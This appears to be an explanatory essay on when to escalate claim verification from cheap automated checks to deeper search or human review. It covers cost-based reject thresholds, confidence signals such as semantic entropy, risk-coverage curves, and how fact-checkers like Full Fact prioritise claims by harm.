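# When to Check a Claim More Deeply: Escalation Tiers in Human and Automated Verification

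## What an escalation tier is and the cost rule behind it

Claim verification means using evidence to determine whether a statement is true. Newsrooms, online platforms, fact-checking organizations and, increasingly, AI systems do it. Nearly all of them face more claims than they can check carefully, so many check in stages. A cheap method gives a first verdict on most claims, and a slower, more expensive method checks some of them further. Each stage is a tier, with its own price, delay and error rate. Escalation means passing a claim to a more expensive tier, and a cascade is a chain of tiers that starts with the cheapest. The main difficulty is deciding which claims to escalate.

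### One claim, three tiers

The claim "face masks cause hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen) appears in AVeriTeC, a public dataset of real claims from fact-checking organizations. Each claim comes with evidence and one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. The evidence on masks refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset's verdict is conflicting evidence.

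At the lowest tier, a language model reads the evidence supplied with a claim and cannot look for more. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave the mask claim and its evidence to a panel of three models, which returned "refuted" with a mean confidence of 0.96. Someone could defend that answer, since Xu takes the dataset's labels as given and does not claim that anyone has independently validated the conflicting ones. This kind of reading takes one call per model and is often wrong, and using a larger model does not automatically make it a higher tier. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, with the relevant evidence mixed in among unrelated passages. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156, largely because it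 declined to decide far more often, and it was no more accurate when it did decide. The sample held extra claims from the two hardest classes, so these scores probably understate how the models would do on an ordinary mix.

One tier up, the model searches for documents. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents *DeepFact-Eval*, an agent built to check long research reports, which follows the usual steps. The agent reads the whole report for context, writes several search queries, and summarizes the documents it finds. It then goes back to each document with follow-up questions to recover details missing from the summary. If the evidence is still too thin and some budget remains, it searches again. Otherwise, it gives a verdict with its reasons.

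All this costs more than a single reading. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system that checks the claims in research papers, reports an average of $3.20 per paper in model calls, and $14.40 where the system also completed an experiment. Search also has limits. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write false news articles and found that a searching agent could not settle some claims attributed to real institutions without an expert or non-public data. A search might not help with the mask claim at all, since the panel already had the evidence for both sides when it picked one.

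The top tier is a person. In the *FactReview* trial, master's and PhD students reviewing a paper on their own found 5.6 of the known issues in 95.6 minutes. With the system's report, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues report that a single difficult claim can take hours to check. To measure accuracy, they hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level experts were checking in their own fields. Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they instead ruled on disputes between the existing verdict and a model's evidence against it. The researchers had planted errors in about four in five of the hidden claims, so the test was harder than most fact-checkers' usual work. Even so, experts make mistakes, and an escalation rule has to account for them.

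### Three decisions that look alike

Whether to check a claim at all depends on how much harm it could do, how far it has spread, and how much the public needs an answer. Researchers call this check-worthiness. A claim can be highly check-worthy even when nobody doubts what the verdict will be.

Whether to accept a quick check's verdict depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much effort a better one would take. This decision comes after the initial check, but it is easily confused with the earlier decision about how closely to examine the claim. *Attacks by Content* (2025), which treats fact-checking as a defence for AI agents that read untrusted material, observes that less intensive checks can settle some claims, either because the stakes are low or because certainty is high. Low stakes are a reason not to look very hard in the first place, while high certainty is a reason to stop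 once someone has looked.

Publishing "not enough evidence" is different from abstaining, because it is a verdict that the available evidence does not settle the claim. A checker that abstains has only declined to give a verdict, and another checker might settle the claim quickly. Xu separates the two by treating "no commit" as a routing state inside the pipeline, not as a fifth verdict. Systems without such a state tend to report abstentions as verdicts. For example, one of the procedures that Pavlíček and colleagues tested can never certify "not enough evidence", so they scored its abstentions as that verdict. That is harmless in an experiment, but in a published fact-check, readers would mistake the model's failure to reach a verdict for a lack of evidence.

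### The rule

Suppose a cheap verdict is in and a human check is available. Accepting the verdict costs nothing more now, but it carries an expected loss: the chance that the verdict is wrong times the cost of a wrong verdict. Escalating costs the price of the human check, and it carries an expected loss too, because the human may also be wrong. So the pipeline should escalate when

A claim is worth escalating to the next tier when (chance the cheap verdict is wrong × cost of a wrong verdict) > (price of the next check + chance the next checker is wrong × cost of a wrong verdict).

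Dividing through by the cost of a wrong verdict turns this rule into a threshold on the chance of error. Escalation is worthwhile when the chance that the current verdict is wrong exceeds the next checker's error rate plus the ratio of the check's cost to the cost of a wrong verdict.

Suppose a human check costs $40 and is wrong 5% of the time. If a wrong verdict costs $400, escalating costs $40 plus an expected $20 for the human's own mistakes. That $60 is 15% of $400, so any verdict with more than a 15% chance of being wrong is worth escalating. If a wrong verdict costs $4,000, the threshold falls to 6%. It never falls below 5%, however high the stakes, because below that level the human is more likely to be wrong than the original verdict. If a wrong verdict costs less than about $42, escalating costs more than it saves, even when the verdict is certain to be wrong.

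The thresholds depend heavily on the 5% error rate. The unaided specialists in *DeepFact* had an error rate of about 39%, which would give thresholds of 49% and 40%. When the same experts judged disputes, their error rate was 9%, which would give 19% and 10%. If a wrong verdict costs far more than a check, the threshold depends almost entirely on how often the next checker is wrong.

The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for a reader of business documents such as checks. Chow gave the machine one more possible output than there were characters to recognize: it could reject. Each outcome carried a loss, which might be in actual dollars, with a misreading worse than a reject and a reject worse than a correct reading. The best machine was the one with the lowest expected loss. A second paper by Chow,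 *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), boiled the design down to a single threshold, and the anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both. The machine should reject whenever its best guess has a chance of error above

(cost of a reject − cost of a correct reading) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading).

A rejected character was sent for "rescan or manual inspection", which is a form of escalation. If a correct verdict costs $0, a reject $60 and an error $400, Chow's formula gives the same 15%. The rule above is therefore Chow's, with the cost of the next checker's mistakes included in the cost of a reject. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove a version with a fallible reviewer and describe the underlying comparison as standard.

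Chow's analysis also raises the $42 floor. If a checker's probabilities are sound and it always gives the most likely verdict, that verdict has at most a 50% chance of being wrong when there are two possible verdicts, and at most 75% when there are four. Escalation is therefore worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about $89 with two verdicts, or about $57 with four.

Some mistakes usually do more harm than others, though the discussion so far has treated them as equal. Calling a dangerous health claim "supported" may do far more damage than calling a sound one "refuted". *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates Chow's rule in a general form that compares the expected loss with the cost of rejecting and allows losses of any size. Yu and colleagues give the example of river water that gets too warm for salmon, where a missed warm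 day costs as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm costs as much as three. If the expert is always right, a forecast of "safe" should go to review when its chance of error is above 1%, and a forecast of "too warm" when it is above 33%. The threshold for checking a claim should likewise depend on which verdict the first checker gave.

### Ten claims

The rule depends on each verdict's chance of error, which nobody can observe directly. A pipeline instead uses a confidence signal, which is any number that estimates how likely a verdict is to be right. The table below shows ten cheap verdicts with their stated confidence. The numbers are invented, except for claim 3's confidence and error, which come from the mask example. A wrong verdict costs $400, so the threshold is a 15% chance of error, and any verdict with confidence under 85% goes to a human.

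| Claim | Stated confidence | Cheap verdict is | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | right | accept |
| 2 | 97% | right | accept |
| 3 | 96% | wrong | accept |
| 4 | 95% | right | accept |
| 5 | 92% | right | accept |
| 6 | 90% | right | accept |
| 7 | 88% | right | accept |
| 8 | 80% | right | escalate |
| 9 | 70% | wrong | escalate |
| 10 | 60% | right | escalate |

Coverage is the share of claims that a checker decides without escalating, here seven in ten, or 70%. Selective risk is the error rate among those claims, here one in seven, or about 14%. Moving the threshold to raise coverage usually raises selective risk too, and plotting selective risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

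Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often verdicts at that confidence turn out right. The seven accepted verdicts have an average confidence of 94%, but only 86% of them are right, so the checker is overconfident there. On the three escalated ones it averages 70% and is right on two, which is about as close as three claims can get. (Measuring calibration properly takes hundreds of verdicts, not ten.)

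The cost rule compares a signal's value with a threshold, so it works less well when the signal is badly calibrated, even if the signal ranks claims well. Good calibration is especially hard to achieve at low thresholds. Yu and colleagues trained an estimator that ranked a model's errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did. When used in the cost rule, however, the estimator sent 44% of days to review, against 31% for Chow's rule on the model's confidence, and its total cost was higher, at 0.567 review-units a day against 0.416. The estimator had to recognize risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 examples.

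In the table, the verdict on claim 3 was wrong, but nobody escalated it because the checker's confidence was high. Claims 8 and 10 went to human checkers even though the pipeline's verdicts were already right. Chow pointed out this second problem in 1970, noting that a reject option also throws out some readings that would have been correct.

The two failures are not equally expensive. Accepting all ten verdicts would cost $800 because two of them are wrong. The threshold lowers the expected cost to $580, while sending all ten to a human would cost $600. A gate that escalated only claims 3 and 9 would cost $120. Most of the gap between $580 and $120 comes from the single confident mistake.

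Higher stakes make this worse. If a wrong verdict costs $4,000, the threshold is 6% and only claims 1 to 4 are accepted without a human check. Coverage drops to 40%, but selective risk rises to one in four because the confident error is now among fewer accepted claims. The expected cost is $5,440, against $2,400 for having a human check all ten. The rule's arithmetic is sound in both cases, but the rule fails here because the 96% figure used in it was wrong.

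### What should decide?

Chow could assume that the probabilities and the losses were known. A verification pipeline has to guess at both, and people who design pipelines disagree about which guess deserves the most trust. There are six main answers to what should send a claim up:

- Harm: escalate the claims that would do the most damage, to the most people, if a wrong verdict stood.
- Doubt: escalate the verdicts that the cheap checker is least sure of.
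- Missing evidence: when the checker lacks what it needs to decide, send the claim to a search before asking anyone for a better opinion.
- The next checker's advantage: escalate only where the next checker is likelier to be right than the present one, by enough to repay its price.
- A tolerated error rate: fix the share of wrong verdicts that the publisher can live with, and set the threshold from past data to keep accepted verdicts within it.
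- No gate: ignore the scores, and either check every claim deeply or pick claims for deep checks by chance.

They differ on three factual questions. The first is whether confidence signals find the errors or mostly miss cases like claim 3. The second is whether the deeper check is better and has the capacity to handle the claims sent to it. The third is whether people who want to get a false claim through, or to overwhelm the checkers, can learn where the threshold is and tailor their claims to it.

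## Escalating by harm and reach: how fact-checking organizations choose

Fact-checking organizations were rationing deep checks long before anyone automated the work, and they usually consider harm first. Their researchers have limited time, so a doubtful but trivial claim can wait while they check one that might get someone hurt.

The cost rule supports them, up to a point. A newsroom rarely has a quick verdict to fall back on, so it leaves alone the claims it doesn't check. The expected loss from ignoring a claim is the chance that it is false times the damage it would do uncorrected. Suppose a researcher has one free day and two claims to check (the numbers are invented). A rumor about a minor celebrity is 90% likely to be false and would do $100 of damage. A claim about a vaccine is only 20% likely to be false but would do $50,000 of damage. Ignoring the rumor costs an expected $90, and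 ignoring the vaccine claim costs $10,000. The vaccine claim would still come first if the rumor were certain to be false, since probability can't exceed 100% and harm has no upper limit.

The argument for putting harm first no longer holds, though, when an alarming claim is almost certainly true, because a fact-checker has nothing to correct. Harm also matters only to the extent that a published check would reduce it. Putting harm first therefore makes most sense among claims that are in real doubt and whose audience a correction could reach.

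### How Full Fact narrows the field

The British charity Full Fact (2025) describes how its team chooses claims to check. One person follows senior politicians' morning broadcast interviews, while colleagues on a monitoring rota search newspapers, websites and social media. Software helps with the rest, including transcripts of television, radio and podcasts. The volume is more than 300,000 sentences a day, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organizations.

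Most of those sentences contain nothing to check. In 2019 the charity's engineers used tens of thousands of human annotations to adapt BERT, a Google language model built to understand text, to label each sentence by the type of claim it makes. The filter removes predictions, for example, because nobody can verify them. According to Full Fact, labelling cuts hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands, and a topic filter then lets a fact-checker look only at, say, health or the economy. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a survey of such systems, describes the purpose as keeping sentences that need no verification out of the rest of the pipeline. The labels identify sentences that can be checked, but the charity leaves most decisions about check-worthiness, or whether a sentence should be checked, to people.

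Some of the remaining claims have already been checked. Matching software searches a store of past fact-checks for the claim closest to a new one, even if it is in another language. AI Singapore's *Building Fact-Checking Systems* (2025) explains that when the software finds a match, the pipeline can link straight to the existing check, and only unmatched claims go on to the search for evidence. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes a tool that compares all the media the charity monitors with its recent checks and sends alerts. One error, which has come up well over 50 times, is to give the number of cases on National Health Service waiting lists as the number of patients, although one patient can be waiting for several treatments. The charity did the research long ago, so each new correction is usually straightforward.

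Matches are rare, however. Full Fact's *Bad information ruins lives* (2021), a set of slides from when the system handled 100,000 sentences a day, reports 0 to 10 matches a day. At that volume, a matcher that wrongly flagged one sentence in a thousand would raise about a hundred false alerts a day while finding at most ten real repeats. As the waiting-list error shows, two sentences can also differ only in that one says "cases" and the other says "patients," yet only one of them is wrong. A person still has to review the matches, but that is far less work than a fresh check.

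Editors then choose among the new claims. Reach comes first in the charity's 2025 account, so editors will usually choose a false claim by the prime minister on national radio over one by a local councillor on local radio. They also favor claims that people repeat often or seem likely to repeat. They weigh the harm a claim might do to the public, to particular groups or to democratic institutions, and the account mentions vaccine misinformation and the aftermath of the 2024 Southport stabbings. Other considerations include how wrong the claim is, whether the charity could get it corrected, whether it is new or tied to breaking news, and whether readers have asked about it and would want to read the answer. Several of these have little to do with harm, and the charity admits that choosing is "not an exact science."

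After that, every claim goes through the same steps, which Full Fact's *How we fact check* sets out. Researchers work out what the speaker meant, including any assumption behind the figures, and ask the speaker for a source. They gather evidence, aiming for at least two sources on the central point, and consult outside experts when needed. A second researcher reviews every article before publication. If the topic is politically sensitive, the director may review it as well. This last step is a small escalation rule based on how much a mistake would harm the charity, rather than on how confident the researcher is.

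### What fact-checkers mean by harm

Few organizations have written down even this much. For *Misinformation as a Harm* (2024), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries. The interviewees overwhelmingly said they couldn't check everything they thought important. All of them prioritized claims that could cause physical harm, such as rumors that provoke attacks or put people off vaccines. One recalled that a child-kidnapping rumor in India had led to multiple deaths. But few could describe any systematic way of comparing harms, and most teams decided case by case, sometimes in a group chat. Large organizations employed 18 of the 23, but there's no obvious reason to expect smaller ones to be more systematic.

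Reach was a difficult criterion to apply. Several interviewees wanted to catch a claim before it spread widely, when a correction could still do some good, but they also worried that checking an obscure claim would only give it publicity. On encrypted messaging apps, they could hardly estimate reach. Practical limits also made it harder to prioritize claims by harm. If a claim would take too long to check, fact-checkers tended to check easier ones first. That is reasonable for any single claim, but it can delay checks of the most harmful ones. Some interviewees thought a claim more urgent when the public had little reliable information about it, though evidence about such claims is often the hardest to find.

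Sehat and colleagues responded with a questionnaire called FABLE, after its five dimensions:

- Fragmentation is the damage a message could do over time to trust between people or in institutions. A fact-checker considers, for instance, whether it attacks the election process.
- Actionability is how likely the message is to prompt directly harmful action. Warning signs include a call to act, a date and time, or somebody's address.
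- Believability is how readily a particular community would accept it, especially where there is little good public information to refute it.
- Likelihood of spread depends on how many followers the people sharing it have, and on whether they have passed on questionable claims before.
- Exploitativeness is the use of people's fears or weaknesses, as when a message is aimed at children or the elderly.

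The researchers compare two posts. One, shared on several platforms, claims that women who take a COVID-19 vaccine cannot get pregnant. In the other, a political candidate accuses a rival of sexual assault. Neither calls for action, so both are low on actionability, and both seem likely to spread. The vaccine post may be more believable, depending on its tone and audience, while the accusation raises more concern about fragmentation. FABLE doesn't determine which post a team should check first, because it produces no total score, and one of the professionals who reviewed it warned against adding the dimensions together. Sehat and colleagues think that people can rank claims within one category of harm much more easily than they can compare a health risk with a ruined reputation, and that an organization has to set a policy for comparing different kinds of harm.

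FABLE therefore helps editors structure an argument, but it is a poor way to sort a queue. Filling it in takes time, at least at first, and fact-checkers are short of time. The evidence for it is also thin. Four professionals tried the questionnaire and liked it, but the researchers say this validation is not robust.

### Three questions and one claim

Cunliffe-Jones (2026), a researcher at the University of Westminster, proposes a stricter test in *Fact-checking what matters*. He studied 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, and looked for what separated those that had done harm from similar ones that hadn't. Harm means an objectively verifiable injury, such as illness, violence, distorted public policy or economic loss. Merely believing something false or feeling a passing emotion doesn't count. A claim passes the test only if past research shows that claims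 like it have caused such harm before, and there is evidence that the circumstances for harm exist this time.

Fact-checkers ask three questions in order. The first is whether believing the claim would leave people with a substantively false understanding. A report that names the wrong winner of an election would do this, but a report that names the wrong type of plane in a crash would not, as long as it is right about what happened and how many people died.

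Next they consider whether enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm. How many is enough depends on the harm. Many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria, but one believer was enough to attack the restaurant. Hurting a large company through a boycott takes thousands. Fact-checkers usually use shares and comments as evidence of belief. When they have no such evidence, they judge how credible the claim would seem, based on factors such as its plausibility, its source and how well it fits a story people already know. A few falsehoods, such as clickbait that spreads a computer virus or a wrong number that enters a bureaucratic process, can do damage even if nobody believes them.

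Finally, they ask whether the believers have the means and the motive to act, either now or after hearing the claim many more times.

The earlier claim that face masks cause hypoxia can illustrate these questions, though Cunliffe-Jones doesn't discuss it. The claim is substantively wrong for healthy people but might not be for a patient with lung disease who wears an N-95 mask for hours. An outbreak gets noticeably worse only if thousands of people stop wearing masks, but a single believer is enough if the harm is one vulnerable person going without protection. Believers always have the means to act, since anyone can take a mask off, but their motive depends on when the claim spreads. During a pandemic with mask mandates, many people are looking for a reason not to wear one, so the claim would rate as an immediate risk and could deserve a day of a researcher's time. In an ordinary year it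 might not, because few people wear masks and the danger is that the claim will be repeated before the next outbreak.

The questions appear to separate harm from falsehood. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint report with the University of Westminster, applies them to 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content from January 2025 to March 2026. It rates 94 as substantively false or misleading but only 46 as having a substantive potential for specific harm, so about half of the substantively false items had little or no such potential. The distinction could save a good deal of effort at an organization like Full Fact, where AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything checked (*What's the harm?*, 2026).

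Nobody has shown that the ratings are right. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have used the model in trials since 2024, and University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers who studied the 2024 trial concluded that it can help to focus limited resources on the most urgent claims. That finding is about how useful the model was to participants. Cunliffe-Jones lists two harder tests that are still to come. One would check whether different people applying the criteria reach the same ratings, and the other would independently compare the predicted harms with what happened afterward. The second will be difficult to run cleanly because a successful fact-check may prevent the harm that the model predicted.

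### Guessing before the verdict

Using the model to choose claims has a more basic problem. The model's first question is whether a claim is false, and Cunliffe-Jones describes fact-checkers answering it with evidence from the fact-check, which an editor deciding what to check doesn't yet have. All 250 claims behind the model had also already failed a check, so they don't show how often an alarming claim turns out to be true. For the mask claim, the answer to the first question depends on the qualification about lung patients that Xu's panel of models missed.

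An editor can get around this by estimating how much harm the claim would do if it were false. That estimate is sensible, but the expected loss also depends on how likely the claim is to be false, which the editor still has to guess.

A quick automated check could work better than a hunch. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) presents RealTiCheck, a system that combines language models with web search to check claims from the current news cycle. On standard test sets it reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. (For each possible verdict, F1 combines precision, the share of claims given that verdict that deserve it, with recall, the share of claims deserving it that receive it. Macro-F1 averages these scores, which run from 0 to 1, across the verdicts.) The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to check 174 claims,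 all less than 24 hours old, and compared the system's verdicts with theirs.

RealTiCheck gathers several pieces of evidence for each claim and calls the claim supported only if a large enough share of them support it. With a threshold of 75%, its "supported" verdicts had a precision of 0.88, so about one in eight disagreed with the professionals. A threshold of 25% balanced precision and recall better, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. Raising the threshold can only remove claims from the supported group, so recall falls or stays the same, and the remaining verdicts are usually more likely to be correct. A simple majority vote often did worse than a tuned threshold, which surprised the researchers.

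The right setting depends on which mistake does more harm. Arya and colleagues suggest minimizing false positives in routine work and maximizing recall during high-stakes events. But a false positive here is an unsupported claim that the system passes as supported, so a publisher who mainly fears endorsing a dangerous rumor would want the strict setting in an emergency. The loose setting would suit a publisher who fears casting doubt on a genuine evacuation order.

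These scores measure agreement with professionals on verdicts, not skill at picking the claims that matter. They also describe the supported claims, while a newsroom looking for falsehoods cares most about the rest. An hour-old claim may lack support only because no reporter has got to it yet. Still, most editors choose without even a rough probability, so getting one within hours and multiplying it by a harm estimate would bring their practice much closer to the cost rule.

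### Whose judgment?

The other complaint about choosing by harm is that the choice depends on who makes it. Arya and colleagues cite a study of two large American fact-checkers, Snopes and PolitiFact, which found that they had only 6.5% of their claims in common between 2016 and 2022. They take this as a sign of poor coordination. It is weaker evidence of inconsistent judgment than it looks, because Snopes developed by checking internet rumors and PolitiFact by checking politicians' statements, and two organizations that avoid duplicating each other's work should overlap very little. The interviews by Sehat and colleagues are more worrying. One editor had read research in which an editor's choices proved to be largely subjective, and wanted a tool that would remove bias from the process. Another interviewee wanted the whole team to see how and why it made each decision, so that no one person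 would control the decisions.

Fact-checkers reply partly by publishing their criteria, which lets outsiders complain when a choice seems to break them. But a list as long as Full Fact's rules out very little, because an editor could justify almost any claim as prominent, novel, harmful or interesting to readers. Structured questions are a stronger reply, because editors must record why a claim seemed dangerous, and someone else can dispute the answer. They would be more convincing if two teams had separately ranked the same claims and produced similar lists.

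The remaining reply is balance, which Full Fact seeks by checking claims from across the political spectrum and from different sides of important debates. This protects the charity's reputation for fairness, which matters because a correction may not do much good if half the audience distrusts its source. But balance can conflict with reducing harm. If one party made most of the dangerous false claims in a given month, choosing claims purely by harm would produce a lopsided set of articles, while an even-handed set would leave some of the worst claims unchecked. No published criterion specifies how much harm an organization should tolerate for the sake of balance, so it probably has to judge how much its influence depends on seeming fair.

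### Meta's queue and what replaced it

On social media, platforms have often shared in choosing what fact-checkers check. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays independent organizations to check posts. According to Full Fact, the company supplies content that it thinks might be misleading and harmful, and partners can add information directly to the posts they check. The platform therefore makes the initial guess at harm, and the fact-checkers choose from what it finds. Some of the people whom Sehat and colleagues interviewed worked with platforms that paid by the number of completed checks, and felt pressure to write as many as possible. Such payment can distort the choice by giving fact-checkers a reason to prefer easy claims to hard ones, regardless of harm.

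Meta has since wound down the program in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate the corrections themselves. No editor ranks the posts, which removes the complaint about editors' politics but also any deliberate ranking by harm. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note. The figure on X, which has run a similar system for longer, was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

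Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the old US program, and that its system needs time to establish itself. Both sets of figures can be right, but that would mean most notes are going to posts that AFP's journalists never chose to check. AFP's list is an imperfect measure, since it reflects one bureau's idea of what matters, and the agency is a paid partner in Meta's program elsewhere. Still, the case for choosing by harm is that missing a vaccine rumor matters more than missing a celebrity rumor, and a count of labelled posts weights them equally.

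Meta still runs the professional program outside the United States, but it wants notes to become its standard method. On September 9, 2026, it announced tests in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step toward ending fact-checking there, but gave no date for the end. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company to keep both systems, partly because notes often rely on professional fact-checks. If Meta stops funding those checks, volunteers may have less to cite on claims that take a researcher a day to settle.

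## Escalating by doubt: verifiers that may decline to answer

Escalating claims by harm requires someone to judge harm, and editors judge it differently. Escalating by doubt avoids that argument. Every claim gets a basic check, the pipeline keeps the verdicts that are probably right, and a more thorough checker takes the rest. Statisticians call this selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's reject option and credits a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener with its modern form, a trade-off between risk and coverage.

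Suppose an automated checker is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and 80 of those errors are among the 200 verdicts with the lowest confidence scores. If people recheck those 200, the 800 accepted verdicts contain 20 errors. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted verdicts, falls from 10% to 2.5%, and people check only a fifth of the claims. No one has to judge which claims would do more harm, such as whether a vaccine rumor is worse than a libel. Human effort also corrects more errors this way, because rechecking a verdict that was already right corrects nothing, however dangerous the claim. Developers can also test confidence scores on claims whose answers are already known, which is much harder to do with predictions of harm.

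### Five ways to measure doubt

Escalating by doubt depends on a score that is low when the verdict is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys candidate scores and sorts them by how much computation and model access they need.

**Token probability** is the probability a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it generates text one token at a time. If the verdict is a single word, its probability can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, the pipeline combines the probabilities of all the tokens and usually adjusts for length, since long answers would otherwise look doubtful just for being long. In a variant called P(True), the pipeline gives the model its own proposed answer and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as the score. The training that turns a raw model into a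 helpful assistant can make these probabilities less well calibrated.

**Stated confidence** is an even simpler measure, obtained by prompting the verifier for a number along with its verdict. Lin and colleagues report that these numbers tend to be high and round, and that they change with the wording of the prompt.

**Agreement among repeated answers** uses the randomness in a model's output. The pipeline asks the same question several times, takes the most common answer, and uses its share of the votes as the confidence. This works well when the answers are fixed labels such as "supported" and "refuted," but in free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would be counted as different answers.

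**Semantic entropy** groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers per question and grouped two together if each implied the other. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the score had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.70 for P(True). (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Because the method detects answers that change from one attempt to the next, it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception from its training data.

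**Probes** are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations and predict whether its answer is right. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains the classifier to predict semantic entropy, which avoids most of the sampling. But probes need training examples, and the similar classifier that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset.

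| Signal | Access needed | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Output probabilities | One run |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One run |
| Agreement | Text only | One run per repeat |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, if it counts answers | About ten runs, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Probe | Internal activations | About one run, after training |

The method in the fourth row can require 90 tests for ten answers, because they make 45 pairs and each pair is tested in both directions. Grouping the answers as you go avoids some of these tests, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a statistical estimate that takes less computation. A newsroom that rents a closed model may be able to use only the three text-based signals.

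### Ten answers to one question

A checker could test the claim that the cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutation called KRAS G12D by asking a model ten times what the drug targets. Farquhar and colleagues use this drug as an example because a model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If the model answers G12C seven times, in various wordings, and G12D three times (an invented split), the seven answers form one group because they imply one another, and the other three form a second. The larger group contradicts the claim, so the verdict is "refuted," with 70% agreement.

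Semantic entropy takes each group's share, multiplies it by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign:

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

Ten identical answers would have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two groups would have 0.69. If the three dissenting answers had each named a different target, the entropy would be 0.94, although agreement would still be 70%. Entropy therefore reflects whether the model's answers split between two options or scatter across several, which the vote share does not.

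In the first section's example, where a wrong verdict costs $400, a claim goes to a person if its chance of error is above 15%. A 7-to-3 split, taken at face value, means a 30% chance of error, so the claim goes to a person. Only splits of 9 to 1 or better would pass. The pipeline should accept a 7-to-3 verdict only if a mistake would cost less than $160.

It's risky to treat the vote share as the probability that a verdict is correct, because it only measures how often the model repeats an answer. A careful pipeline would check how often past 7-to-3 verdicts were correct. If 90% of them were, it should accept a new 7-to-3 verdict. Ten answers are also a small sample. A model that gives the same answer 90% of the time will still give it seven or fewer times in about 7% of ten-answer samples.

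### Drawing the curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a signal performs at every threshold. It is made by sorting the verdicts from most to least confident, accepting them one at a time, and recording the error rate among those accepted so far. The table below shows the results for the ten invented verdicts from the first section, where the verdicts on claims 3 and 9 were wrong. The second column of results uses another invented signal for the same verdicts, which ranks claim 3 eighth and claim 9 last.

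| Coverage | Selective risk, stated confidence | Selective risk, second signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 22% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

Both columns end at 20% because the order doesn't matter at full coverage. An uninformative signal would stay near 20% at every coverage level. At 70% coverage, each signal sends three claims to a person, but stated confidence leaves one error among the accepted verdicts and the second signal leaves none. At $400 per wrong verdict, switching to the second signal reduces the expected cost from $580 to $180 with no extra human work. The average of each column roughly approximates the area under the curve, a common one-number summary in which lower is better. It is 16% for stated confidence and 4% for the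 second signal.

An average over coverage levels doesn't show where a signal goes wrong, so the error rate at the coverage you can use in practice is usually more useful. For example, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that at 80% coverage, one small model's error rate on science questions was 27% when it verified its own answers and 37% when its average token likelihood was used instead.

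The top of the table is the least trustworthy part because it rests on a handful of verdicts. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) gives a standard bound on the sampling error at a fixed threshold. By that bound, it takes about 740 accepted verdicts to be 95% sure that the measured risk is within five percentage points of the true risk. With 100 accepted verdicts, the margin is nearly 14 points.

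### Ranking is enough for the curve but not for the cost rule

A stricter threshold can make the accepted verdicts less reliable. In the stated-confidence column, reducing coverage from 80% to 30% raises selective risk from 12.5% to 33%. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that raising the threshold never raises selective risk if the signal is rank-calibrated, meaning that for any two thresholds, the verdicts scoring between them are wrong at least as often as the verdicts scoring above both.

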